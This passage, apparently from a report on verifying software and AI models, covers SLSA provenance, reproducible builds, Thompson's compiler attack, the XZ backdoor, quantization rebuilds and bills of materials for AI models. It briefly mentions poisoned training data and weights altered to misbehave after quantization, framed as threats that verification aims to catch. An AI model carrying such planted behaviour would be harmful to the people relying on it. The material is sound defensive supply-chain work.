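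SLSA's source track is aimed at this gap. Requiring a second person's review would have kept the keyv and GHAPPIER code out unless the attackers had also deceived or impersonated the reviewer. Users could also insist on a signed record of that review. But many popular packages have only one maintainer, who can't act as the second reviewer.

GitHub offers a remedy that a sole maintainer can use. @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026) describes staged publishing, which GitHub made generally available on npm in May 2026. A workflow uploads a release to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. If TanStack had restricted its workflow to staged releases, the stolen token could only have put the 84 versions in the queue. Staged publishing is optional, though, and the attacks on keyv and @dforge-core/dforge-mcp came after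 its launch. It also relies on maintainers checking each release closely, and they could easily miss one line in 99 kilobytes.

Users can also check more of the details in the records. According to Boost Security, the intruders published more than 30 of the malicious Red Hat packages in June from short-lived branches with a counterfeit release workflow, leaving the protected main branch untouched. The provenance was valid, but GitHub's format includes the branch, so a user who accepted only releases from main could have rejected them. For GHAPPIER the branch was the expected one, so a user would have had to compare the workflow file in the named commit with the one used for the previous release and ask why it had just changed.

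Provenance rules out some attacks. SLSA's specification cites the Codecov attack, in which somebody used leaked credentials to place an altered file where customers downloaded it, and the event-stream attack, in which an attacker published a malicious package without changing its source code. Neither file could have had a valid record from the right repository. This protects only users who refuse packages without a record. To reach them, attackers have to go through the project's real pipeline, where they leave a commit or a workflow run for investigators to find. Most packages on the large registries currently have no record.

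### Records for training runs

In October 2023 Google's security engineers proposed extending SLSA to machine learning by treating a training run as a build. They reasoned that if a dataset is found to contain planted material, or a training library is found to have a serious flaw, a company with provenance records can look up every model that used it instead of relying on its staff's memory.

The fields carry over quite easily. For a model like the hospital's Qwen, a training record would contain roughly the following:

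| Field | Content for a training run |
|---|---|
| Subject | The hash of every weight and configuration file |
| Builder | The computing cluster and the system that schedules jobs on it |
| External parameters | The model's architecture, the step size and its schedule, the proportions of the data mixture, the random seeds |
| Resolved dependencies | Hashes of the datasets, the training code, the software libraries and any earlier model that training started from |
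| Invocation | The run's identifier, with its start and end times |

A model passes through several stages, and each would need its own record. Pretraining, the main training run, would produce one record. Fine-tuning would produce another, which would list the pretrained weights among its inputs, and quantization would produce a third. A verifier would start from the file on the hospital's disk and work backwards, checking that the hash of each input matches the subject of the record before it. If one uploader left out a record, the verifier could not trace the file back any further.

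Quantization, the last stage, is the easiest to record. It takes one machine and far less time than training, and its only inputs are the original weights, the conversion program and a few settings. An uploader could run the job on a hosted build platform and get a provenance record with existing tools, although 54 gigabytes of weights would probably need a bigger machine than the free ones. That record would connect the hospital's quantized copy to Alibaba's published hash, which the copy's own hash cannot do.

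Large training runs are much harder to record accurately because engineers restart them from checkpoints and sometimes change the step size partway through. A record with a single set of parameters would be false, so the platform would have to log every intervention or produce a separate record for each segment of the run.

Another difficulty is the shared storage that holds checkpoints between stages. TanStack's cache was the same kind of storage, and it was missing from the records. To close the gap, the platform would have to hash each checkpoint and each portion of the data when writing it, and again when another stage loads it. This hashing takes little compute compared with the training itself.

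Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. GitHub can vouch for npm packages because it runs the builds and is separate from the developers. A company that trains a large model usually does so on a cluster it manages itself, so it would be signing the record of its own claims, which the buyer wants to check. Such a record would still help against an outside intruder and might expose an insider, but it would not help against a supplier who lied about the data. A dataset's hash in the record also doesn't prove that the run used that dataset, and proving that takes separate methods. Even a true entry only identifies the data and doesn't show whether somebody planted material in it.

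Existing tools cover parts of this. Engineers have demonstrated SLSA provenance for small image classifiers, which can be trained on an ordinary build service. GitHub can issue a provenance record for any file that a workflow on its service produces, which could include a small fine-tuned model or adapter. Many teams compare training runs with experiment trackers such as MLflow, which already store settings, dataset versions and code versions. This is most of the content of a provenance record, but it is stored for the team's own use, and people with access can usually edit it.

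An OMS signature covers only the finished files. A fully open release such as Ai2's lets an outsider see what most of the fields in a build provenance record would contain, which is more informative than a list of hashes. But documentation does not provide a signed link between the training inputs and the final weights.

### Records from closed-source vendors

The vendor of the hospital's scheduling program could issue an in-toto record for every installer, but its most useful fields would mean little to the hospital because the repository is private and the commit hash identifies source code that the officer cannot read. The officer could still check the installer's hash against the record and notice if a release came from a different repository or build platform than the previous one.

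SLSA's specification leaves buyers to judge whether a vendor's claims are credible. It suggests preferring vendors who back up their claims with evidence, writing SLSA into contracts, or requiring certification by a trusted auditor. It includes case studies of SLSA's use inside a company (Google) and in open source (the Linux company SUSE), but none for vendors selling to customers.

A verification summary attestation could suit vendors better. An auditor or another trusted verifier examines the detailed records and signs a short statement that the file with a given hash reached a given SLSA level under a named policy. The hospital then has only one signature to check, and the vendor does not have to reveal the names of its repositories and internal systems. However, the hospital has to accept the verifier as a trust root.

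The reliability of such a summary would depend on how recently and closely the auditor had inspected the build servers. An auditor who approved SolarWinds' build servers before the intrusion, and afterwards checked only the records those servers produced, would probably have approved the malicious update.

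## Rebuilding: can an independent party produce the same bytes?

An auditor who approves the records from a vendor's build servers still has to trust those servers. Anyone with the source code can avoid this by rebuilding the program on a different machine and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the released file. If the hashes match, the original server did not add anything to the program.

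The comparison is only useful if untampered builds always produce the same bytes. Levsen (2026), a long-standing developer of the Debian operating system, gives the usual definition in the talk *reproduce.debian.net*, which is that a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the artefacts.

Users of a provenance record have to trust the platform that signed it. If the build is reproducible, they can check the platform by rebuilding the file, and a single honest rebuilder is enough to expose tampering. Rebuilders also need a list of the tools that went into a build. Cannon (2026) notes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that if one of those tools turns out to be compromised, rebuilders can use the list to find the affected packages, even if the bytes never matched.

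Rebuilding would have exposed some attacks that valid signatures and provenance did not. Malware entered the SolarWinds and TanStack releases during the build, so a clean rebuild from the official source would have produced different bytes. Rebuilding would not have exposed the keyv or GHAPPIER attacks, because the malware was in the commit a rebuilder would have compiled.

### How Debian does it

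Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of open-source packages. Its developers have worked on reproducible builds since 2013. Levsen describes how a rebuild works:

1. When Debian's own server builds a package, it writes a file that lists the exact versions of the tools and libraries on the machine.
2. A rebuilder's program reads this list and downloads the same versions from an archive.
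3. It compiles the source code with them in an isolated environment.
4. It compares the result, bit for bit, with the package that Debian distributes.

In May 2026, 97.2% of packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in the next Debian release, code-named forky, passed this test, and 512 source packages failed. The rate for security updates to the current release was lower, at 82.7%, but that was only 15 failures.

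Reproducible Builds, a project that coordinates this work across many operating systems, also runs a stricter test that deliberately changes the conditions between two builds of the same package. In that test, 95.4% of forky packages produced identical bytes and 3.3% produced different bytes. Most of the rest failed to compile.

*Re: bits from the release team* (2026) includes the announcement that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Since 9 May, Debian has kept new packages out of its next release if they don't reproduce, along with updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Older packages that don't reproduce can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions. Levsen thinks reaching 100% reproducibility is a political decision, not a technical one.

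A Debian user can run a small program that lists which installed packages failed to reproduce. On the machine in Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 had failed. Users of such a list have to trust whoever did the rebuilding, and Levsen asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him. Debian had five or six rebuilding services at the time, and he wanted more people to run their own.

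### Why honest builds differ

*Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) sorts the causes of mismatches into uncontrolled inputs and nondeterminism. Uncontrolled inputs are details of the build environment that end up in the file, such as the time, folder name or machine settings. Nondeterminism is variation within the build itself, for instance when several processor cores handle files at once and the output follows the order in which they finish. Levsen's slide of common causes emphasizes timestamps, listing them six times before folder names.

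Developers can remove many of these differences by using a fixed date or sorting the files, but they have to find the cause first. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) examined 86,317 mismatched packages for Nix, a package manager that closely controls the build environment. Dates appeared in 14.8% of them, and all the study's automatic checks together explained only 19.7%.

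Identical rebuilds are much less common on registries that don't require reproducibility. Cannon points out that PyPI has no defined way to do a reproducible build. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues of 12,180 popular PyPI releases, in which two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in 15.4% and 19.1% of rebuilds. For Java, *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) cites a finding that 25% of 14,156 files on the Maven registry were identical when rebuilt.

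So if the hospital's security officer rebuilt the PDF library and got a different hash, tampering would be an unlikely explanation. A weaker test might still be useful. *They don't care about this* (2026) distinguishes bit-by-bit reproducibility from semantic reproducibility, in which the two files may differ but must behave identically. Dietrich and colleagues wrote a tool that uses fixed rules to rewrite both packages into a common form and compares the results. Among rebuilds from equivalent source code, it accepted 60.2% of those made by one rebuild tool and 78.9% of those made by the other. Users also have to trust the rules, because an attacker could try to hide a change among the differences that the rules ignore.

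Rebuilders also need to know which commit a release came from. Another study in the same summary looked at 2,984 PyPI packages and found that version tags, the labels developers put on commits, appeared to lead to the right commit for about 85% of them. For the rest, auditors would have had to search more than 10 million commits.

Rebuilds get harder over time. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, checks reproducibility when it publishes an app. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this check. Of these, 83% still built, and 94% of those builds were identical to the published app, so about 78% passed again. Most failures came from dependencies that were no longer available. A buyer who wants independent confirmation should therefore get it when a release comes out rather than after an incident.

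Distributors can also break reproducibility. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had done so for the messaging app Signal.

### Thompson's compiler

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack that rebuilding cannot detect by itself. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, concerns compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with an older version of the same compiler. Thompson's attack uses this:

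1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker restores the original source code.

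Anyone who now reads the source code of the compiler or the login program finds nothing wrong, but recompiling the compiler with the installed version produces another compromised compiler, which will compromise the login program too.

Independent rebuilders don't help if they all use the same compromised compiler, and Debian's method requires them to use the same tools as the original server. Root.cz's *Reprodukovatelná kompilace aneb Debian proti CIA* points out that everyone would get the same result from the same corrupted process.

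David A. Wheeler's answer, which he calls diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler, A the suspect compiler itself and T the other compiler. Write X(s) for the file that compiler X produces from s. The check has four steps:

1. Confirm that A(s) = A, so that the compiler reproduces itself.
2. Compile s with T to get B = T(s).
3. Compile s with B to get C = B(s).
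4. Compare C with A.

A and B have different bytes because A and T generate machine instructions differently. But A and B both come from s, so they should behave the same way and produce the same output when given s, which means B(s) = A(s) = A. If A contains Thompson's attack and T doesn't, then B and C are clean, and C differs from A.

T may have bugs, or even a backdoor, as long as it contains no attack on this particular compiler. To evade detection, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in a coordinated way. The method needs a compiler whose output is reproducible, and it proves only that A corresponds to s, so it doesn't detect malicious code that is visible in s.

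### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of its maintainer, Lasse Collin, and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a backdoor.

The backdoor's machine code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that unpacked it during a build was only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that Linux distributions normally compile. On some systems, the SSH server, which handles remote logins, loads the XZ library, and the backdoor let the holder of a particular private key run commands on those systems. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in late March after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. By then it had reached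 test versions of Debian and Fedora but not their stable releases.

A rebuilder who started from the release archive, as Debian's method does, would have run the script, produced the same library with the same backdoor and reported a match. The malicious code was already in the source, and nobody tampered with the steps from source to package.

Rebuilding from the public repository would have produced a library without the backdoor, because nothing in the repository unpacked the hidden code. The rebuilt library's hash would have differed from that of the distributed one, which would have alarmed someone who knew that earlier releases had matched. Comparing the release archive with the repository would also have revealed the extra script, but release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks. This kind of difference is called "packaging noise" in the study of PyPI commits.

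If distributions had accepted only code from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the script there, where other people could read it, though few may have done so. IT之家's *报告称过去 1 年 23 个互联网开源“地基”项目中，11 个只靠 1~2 人支撑维护* (2026) cites a Reddit user's count in which Collin was the only regular contributor to xz in the year to October 2026.

### Closed vendor code

The hospital cannot rebuild its scheduling program because the vendor keeps the source code private. The vendor could rebuild each release on a separate set of servers. This would be a good defence against intruders like those at SolarWinds, but the hospital would have to take the vendor's word for the result. An outside firm could do the rebuild under a confidentiality agreement, if the vendor allowed it.

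Attestable builds don't require anyone else to see the code. The vendor runs the build in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of what code ran. *Attestable Audit* (2026) sets out a version for private source code:

1. The vendor gives the builder, a program inside the isolated environment, the source code S and the build configuration Conf.
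2. The builder computes the hashes H(S) and H(Conf).
3. It compiles the code into a program B and computes a measurement m(B), which is a fingerprint of the program.
4. The hardware signs a report that covers H(S), H(Conf) and m(B).

The vendor publishes the three values and the signed report but keeps the source code and configuration private. In this design it also keeps B private, and B runs on servers that the verifier can't inspect. The hospital, however, receives its program, so it would want a report that covers the installer's hash.

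From such a report, the officer would learn that the installer came from source code with a certain hash, but not what the code does. If an auditor had reviewed the code and signed a statement about the same hash, the officer could connect the review to the installer. The SolarWinds intruders would have had a harder time swapping in their file during compilation, because software outside the isolated environment shouldn't be able to change files inside it. If they had swapped it in earlier, H(S) would have changed, but only someone who knew the correct hash would have noticed.

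*Kettle* (2026) describes a trade-off in which verifiers don't have to repeat the build but must trust the hardware and its maker instead of the people who run the build servers. They also need to know the measurement of a genuine builder, or an attacker could run a malicious builder on genuine hardware. *Attestable Audit* therefore requires the builder to be either open source and reproducible or publicly available as a finished program.

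Cryptography may eventually make the special hardware unnecessary. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) studies compilation that also produces a mathematical proof that a particular compiler turned particular source code into a particular program. A verifier could check the proof without repeating the build. Stronger guarantees of this kind generally take more computation.

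### Repeating a training run

Training a model twice with the same data, code and settings usually produces different weights, so a verifier who has all three usually can't confirm a model by retraining it and comparing hashes.

Rounding is the main reason that retraining a model can produce different bytes. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. But (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A graphics card adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and how it groups them can depend on its design, the software version and sometimes which part of the chip finishes first. Large training runs split the work over many cards, and the order in which the cards combine their results also matters.

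Training then magnifies the differences. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so a change in the last digit of one weight affects the next gradient and, through it, nearly every weight. After thousands of steps, the two models may perform equally well, but their hashes differ. Random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, are easier to reproduce because developers can record the seeds.

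*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how to get identical weights from different graphics cards. The scheme is called optimistic because users accept the trainer's result unless an auditor repeats the run and contests it. The trainer computes each intermediate result in higher precision than the final weights need and then rounds it. Rounding nearly always removes the small differences between cards, except when a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. For example, if one card gets 0.734999 and another gets 0.735001, rounding to two decimals gives 0.73 and 0.74. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded the close cases, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

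Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training exactly on three types of NVIDIA card, for an image model with 23 million weights and a version of the language model GPT-2 with 117 million. The hospital's Qwen model has about 230 times as many weights as that version of GPT-2.

*Verde* (2025) reduces the work of settling disputes over training results. Several companies run the same training job, and at least one of them has to be honest. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they diverged and repeats only the disputed operation. Repeated halving could find that step among a million with about 20 comparisons. Verde comes with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of floating-point operations on any graphics card, so that an honest company never loses a dispute because its card rounds differently.

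A fixed order of operations leaves parts of the card idle. On some machines it made training DistilBERT, a small language model, take about four times as long. Small matrix multiplications took about three times as long. RepOps also needs hardware that follows a common standard for arithmetic, which NVIDIA cards generally do at 32 bits but less often at 16. RepOps works only when each company trains on a single card, and *Verde* leaves runs on many cards to future work.

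An auditor of a large model would also need the training data, which the developer may be unwilling to share, and enough money for a second training run. Cheaper methods, such as proof-of-learning, check only parts of a run and accept small differences.

### Repeating a quantization

Quantization is a better candidate for rebuilding than training, because one machine can do it and the original weights are often public. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) investigated whether an outsider can rebuild popular quantized models. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, the format of the open-source program llama.cpp. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers.

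They treated a quantized file Q as the output of a function, Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), with these inputs:

- W is the set of full-precision weights.
- θ is the recipe, meaning the precision at which the program stores each part of the model.
- C is a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. Some publishers don't use one.
- M is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer, which splits text into units, and the chat template, which formats conversations.
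- E is the environment, including the version of llama.cpp, the compiler that built it and the type of processor.

Liu and Tsai picked one representative file from each of 198 repositories. They checked whether the full-precision weights and any calibration file the publisher had used were available, and whether the program version and environment were recorded. None met all these conditions. The weights and any calibration file used were available for 148, but this count includes fine-tuned models for which only the parent's weights were public. The number fell to 111 if the repository itself had to supply the full-precision GGUF file.

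The count is zero partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, which publishers write to describe their models. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp version, but none listed the compiler, processor type or floating-point setting of the build.

A missing record doesn't prove that a file can't be reproduced, so they tried to rebuild some. They chose four Qwen repositories from a publisher that discloses more than most, and took two quantized files from each, one in 4-bit Q4_K_M format and one in 8-bit Q8_0. Using only the information on the cards, they matched just one of the eight files. They then supplied two missing inputs.

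One was the recipe, meaning the precision of each tensor (one of the tables of numbers that make up a model). A label such as Q4_K_M refers to a standard preset, but for the newer Qwen models the publisher had stored some tensors at a different precision. Liu and Tsai could copy the recipe from the files' headers, which list the precision of every tensor.

The other was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction. Many processors can compute a × b + c in a single operation that rounds once, instead of rounding after both the multiplication and the addition. During quantization, llama.cpp searches for the best scale for each small block of weights. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks, and therefore the stored numbers. Compilers for Arm processors, which Apple's computers use, turn contraction on by default, while the standard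 build for x86 processors, which most PCs use, leaves it off.

The table gives the number of tensors that matched the published file.

| File | Tensors | Arm, card only | Arm, with recipe | Arm, with recipe and contraction off | x86, with recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 140 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 140 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 184 | 252 | 441 | 441 |
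| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 141 | 141 | 141 | 170 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 298 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 298 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

With both inputs, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on Arm. Two of the Arm failures came from a single tensor containing blocks of zeros, which the two processor types write differently although the values are the same. The 4-bit file of Qwen2.5-7B did not match in any configuration. Its publisher had used an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts to the exact processor it is compiled on, and Liu and Tsai could not identify that processor.

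A separate test of contraction used a 1.5-billion-weight model in four formats. On one machine, the same program always gave the same bytes. The output differed between an Arm and an x86 machine in three of the four formats, and turning contraction off made all four identical. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 without contraction and 10.744 with it, a gap well within the margin of error. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

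The calibration file was a bigger obstacle. Liu and Tsai had used the publisher's own file for the successful rebuilds. When they tried to recompute it for the smallest model from the same weights, sample text and llama.cpp version, none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but this changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model. A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file, not just a description of how to make it.

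Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest listing the hashes of the full-precision weights and the calibration file, the recipe, the environment and the remaining components. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and publish signed reports in a transparency log of whether their results matched. Users could read these reports without rebuilding anything. SLSA's provenance format has general fields that could hold the same information, but the format does not require it.

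Checking a random sample of the file would be a poor substitute for a full rebuild. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks, checking k random blocks finds at least one altered block with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−km/N). A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are altered, a verifier has to check roughly 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file, for a 95% chance of finding one. The verifier still has to download all 14 gigabytes, because a simple hash of the original weights can only be checked against the whole file. If only one block is altered, the verifier would have to check nearly all of them. Liu and Tsai also tried to separate harmless rounding differences from tampering statistically, but their test missed a targeted edit.

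The trial covered few model families and only quantization on ordinary processors. Other popular methods run on graphics cards, where exact rebuilding may not work and attestation might be needed instead. The manifest fixes the inputs but doesn't show that they are harmless. A publisher could choose a malicious calibration file, or start from weights made to misbehave only after quantization, and the rebuild would still match.

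The hospital could avoid relying on an unknown uploader by downloading Alibaba's original weights, checking them and converting them with llama.cpp on its own machine. It would still have to trust Alibaba and llama.cpp. If it kept a record of the version, recipe and calibration file, it could repeat the conversion later to confirm that nobody had altered the copy in use.

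## Supplier declarations: bills of materials, vendor attestations, model cards and data summaries

A supplier can tell a buyer things that no hash, signature or rebuild would reveal, such as which libraries a program contains, how staff protect the build servers and what text a model was trained on. The buyer can check some of these statements but must trust the supplier on the rest, and a single document can contain both kinds.

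*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) gives a sample declaration for a training dataset. The paper is an individual's proposal to the IETF, an internet standards body, and expired in October 2026. One entry in the declaration is the root of a Merkle tree built from the hashes of 15 million documents, which lets the supplier prove that a particular document was in the declared dataset. Another entry reads "all_licensed: true", and a third records that a search for planted text flagged no documents. The supplier signs all three together. The signature proves who made the licensing claim, but not that the claim is correct.

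### Bills of materials for software

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a program's components. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

Suppose the hospital's programmers write a small program that sends referral letters to the Qwen model. They use LiteLLM, an open-source Python package that lets a program call many different language models in the same way. A shortened CycloneDX SBOM would look like this:

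```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "metadata": {
    "component": { "type": "application", "name": "letter-summaries", "version": "1.0" }
  },
  "components": [
    { "type": "library", "name": "litellm", "version": "1.82.7",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.7" },
    { "type": "library", "name": "httpx", "version": "0.28.1",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/httpx@0.28.1" }
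  ]
}
```

A package URL (purl) combines a component's registry, name and version in one identifier. A full software bill of materials (SBOM) can list hundreds of components with their hashes and licences, and the dependencies between them.

An SBOM is most useful for finding known flaws. Public databases such as OSV, which covers open-source packages, use the same identifiers as SBOMs. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), the entry for a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, lists versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, so a scanner that compared the hospital's SBOM with the database would report a match. If the hospital had SBOMs for all its programs, it could search them in seconds for a flaw like Log4Shell instead of examining every machine.

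This only works after somebody has found the flaw and written the entry. OSV published its entry at 16:15 UTC on 24 March, more than five and a half hours after the first malicious upload. By then PyPI had blocked the packages. An SBOM would have helped the hospital clean up but would not have prevented the installation.

Many matches are false alarms, because a program may contain a flawed library and never use the flawed part. A vendor can issue a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement to explain that a listed flaw does not affect its product. This saves the hospital work, but if the code is closed, the statement is another claim the hospital can't easily check.

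### Bills of materials for models

CycloneDX added a component type for machine learning models in 2023. In 2024, SPDX 3.0 added an AI profile and a dataset profile, which are sets of extra fields. The table shows how an AI-BOM could describe the hospital's quantized copy of Qwen.

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 | Can the hospital check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file and its hash | Component of type "machine-learning-model" | AI package | Yes, by hashing the file |
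| Original model | Pedigree | "descendantOf" relationship | Yes, if it can repeat the quantization exactly |
| Training data | Datasets in the model card section | Dataset package, with a "trainedOn" relationship | Hardly at all |
| Test results | Quantitative analysis | Metrics | Partly, by repeating the tests |
| Known limitations | Considerations | Limitations | Only those that it finds in its own tests |
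| Licence | Licences | Declared licence | Partly, by comparing it with Alibaba's own page |

SPDX's dataset profile also has fields for how the data was collected and cleaned, its known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. The Coalition for Secure AI wants a more detailed manifest, including an exact version and checksum for each source, the web address or data broker it came from, and counts of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The coalition also counts web crawlers and data-cleaning tools as part of the supply chain, because a compromised package in one of them could silently alter the training data.

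CycloneDX and SPDX files can both hold hashes, and a supplier can sign the whole file, so Sharif's objection that these formats provide no cryptographic verification of a model's lineage is slightly too strong.

Model weights have no equivalent of OSV matching. Matching works for libraries because everyone who installs litellm 1.82.7 gets the same code, and a later version usually removes the flaw. A model's flaws are harder to attach to a version number. If researchers found that the original Qwen model gave dangerous advice about a drug, a quantized copy would probably do the same despite its different hash, while a fine-tuned copy might not.

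A database can list the hashes of known malicious weight files, but an attacker could evade it by changing one bit. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects reports on flaws in AI systems, but some of its entries, such as *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), concern ordinary software. The declared parent model is probably the most useful field. If uploaders filled it in honestly, a warning about one model could reach the owners of all its derivatives. The loader code that comes with a model is ordinary software, so existing scanners can check it.

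The security company Kaspersky expects that in 2027 attackers will spread open models with deliberately altered weights, according to IT-Online. The hospital could find such a model by searching its AI-BOMs only after somebody had identified the model and published a warning.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security, scans software for known flaws and can also generate SBOMs. Attackers began breaking into the project in late February 2026. Aqua replaced its credentials after disclosing the incident on 1 March, but not all at once. AVID's entry suggests that the attackers may have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

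On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version, Trivy 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, which runs the scanner in GitHub workflows, to credential-stealing code. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) puts the exposure at about three hours for the Trivy release and twelve for trivy-action. Aqua Security (2026) admitted that its early containment had been incomplete. It also said it had no indication that its commercial products were affected, because it builds them in a separate environment, but customers had no obvious way to confirm this.

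LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline as a security check. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the pipeline automatically downloaded the latest version of Trivy, which was malicious and sent the pipeline's credentials to the attackers. On 24 March the attackers uploaded litellm 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI, without needing to change LiteLLM's source repository. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes Trivy only as the believed origin of the compromise, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states the connection as fact.

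The two accounts also differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and its timeline puts the first user report after 79 minutes. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Based on LiteLLM's usual traffic of about 1,700 installs a minute, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs took the newest version.

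An SBOM for litellm 1.82.7 could have listed every dependency correctly and still given no sign of trouble, because the malware was in LiteLLM's own package. It would not have listed Trivy, which was a pipeline tool and does not ship with LiteLLM.

CycloneDX can record the steps and tools of a build in its "formulation" section, and SPDX 3 can record build tools with a "usesTool" relationship. But the US government's 2021 minimum elements for an SBOM do not include build tools. A 2025 draft revision adds a tool name, but this is the name of the tool that generated the SBOM.

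LiteLLM itself would have gained most from a list of its build tools. Five days passed between the malicious Trivy release and the malicious LiteLLM uploads. In that time, the company could have searched its build records for Trivy 0.69.4 and learned that it needed to replace its credentials. The list would have needed the exact version, since an entry such as "Trivy, latest" would not have shown which builds were at risk. Customers would have gained less, though those who saw that LiteLLM used Trivy and recognized the risk could have delayed their updates.

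Users had a simpler defence in a lock file, a list of exact versions and hashes that the installer enforces. If users had installed from a lock file made before the attack, pip would not have installed the new versions. LiteLLM says its official Docker image was unaffected because it used fixed versions. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer skip any release less than, say, three days old. That would have avoided the March packages and a malicious LiteLLM release in October, which PyPI blocked within two hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception so that the cooldown doesn't delay them.

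### Assessing the vendor of a closed program

The hospital cannot read the source code of its scheduling program, and the vendor may not give it an SBOM. Buyers in this position usually look at the vendor's development practices instead, through a self-attestation, an audit report or a contract.

The US government had the best-known self-attestation form. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, a presidential order called for better software security. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies in September 2022 to collect attestations from software vendors, and the White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk. A senior person at the vendor signed it to confirm, among other things, that the company protected its build environments, made a good-faith effort to secure its source code supply chain and checked its software for vulnerabilities.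 Lying on the form could be a crime.

OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form and contractually require vendors to supply an SBOM on request. They must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and make their own security policies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the administration had earlier withdrawn a plan to add the form to federal procurement rules.

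Lipner, who heads SAFECode, an industry group for software security, disputes the complaint about burden, arguing that any company with a mature security program would meet the requirements anyway. His main criticism was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) expects more uncertainty for vendors, who may now face different demands from each agency. Vought's memo gives no evidence that the form failed to improve security. If Lipner is right, the form changed little at companies with mature programs, and its value would have come mostly from the others, which had to either improve or sign something false.

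An audit involves someone other than the vendor. A common type is SOC 2, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes its system and its controls, such as who can approve a release, and an accounting firm examines them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The hospital would normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read either report.

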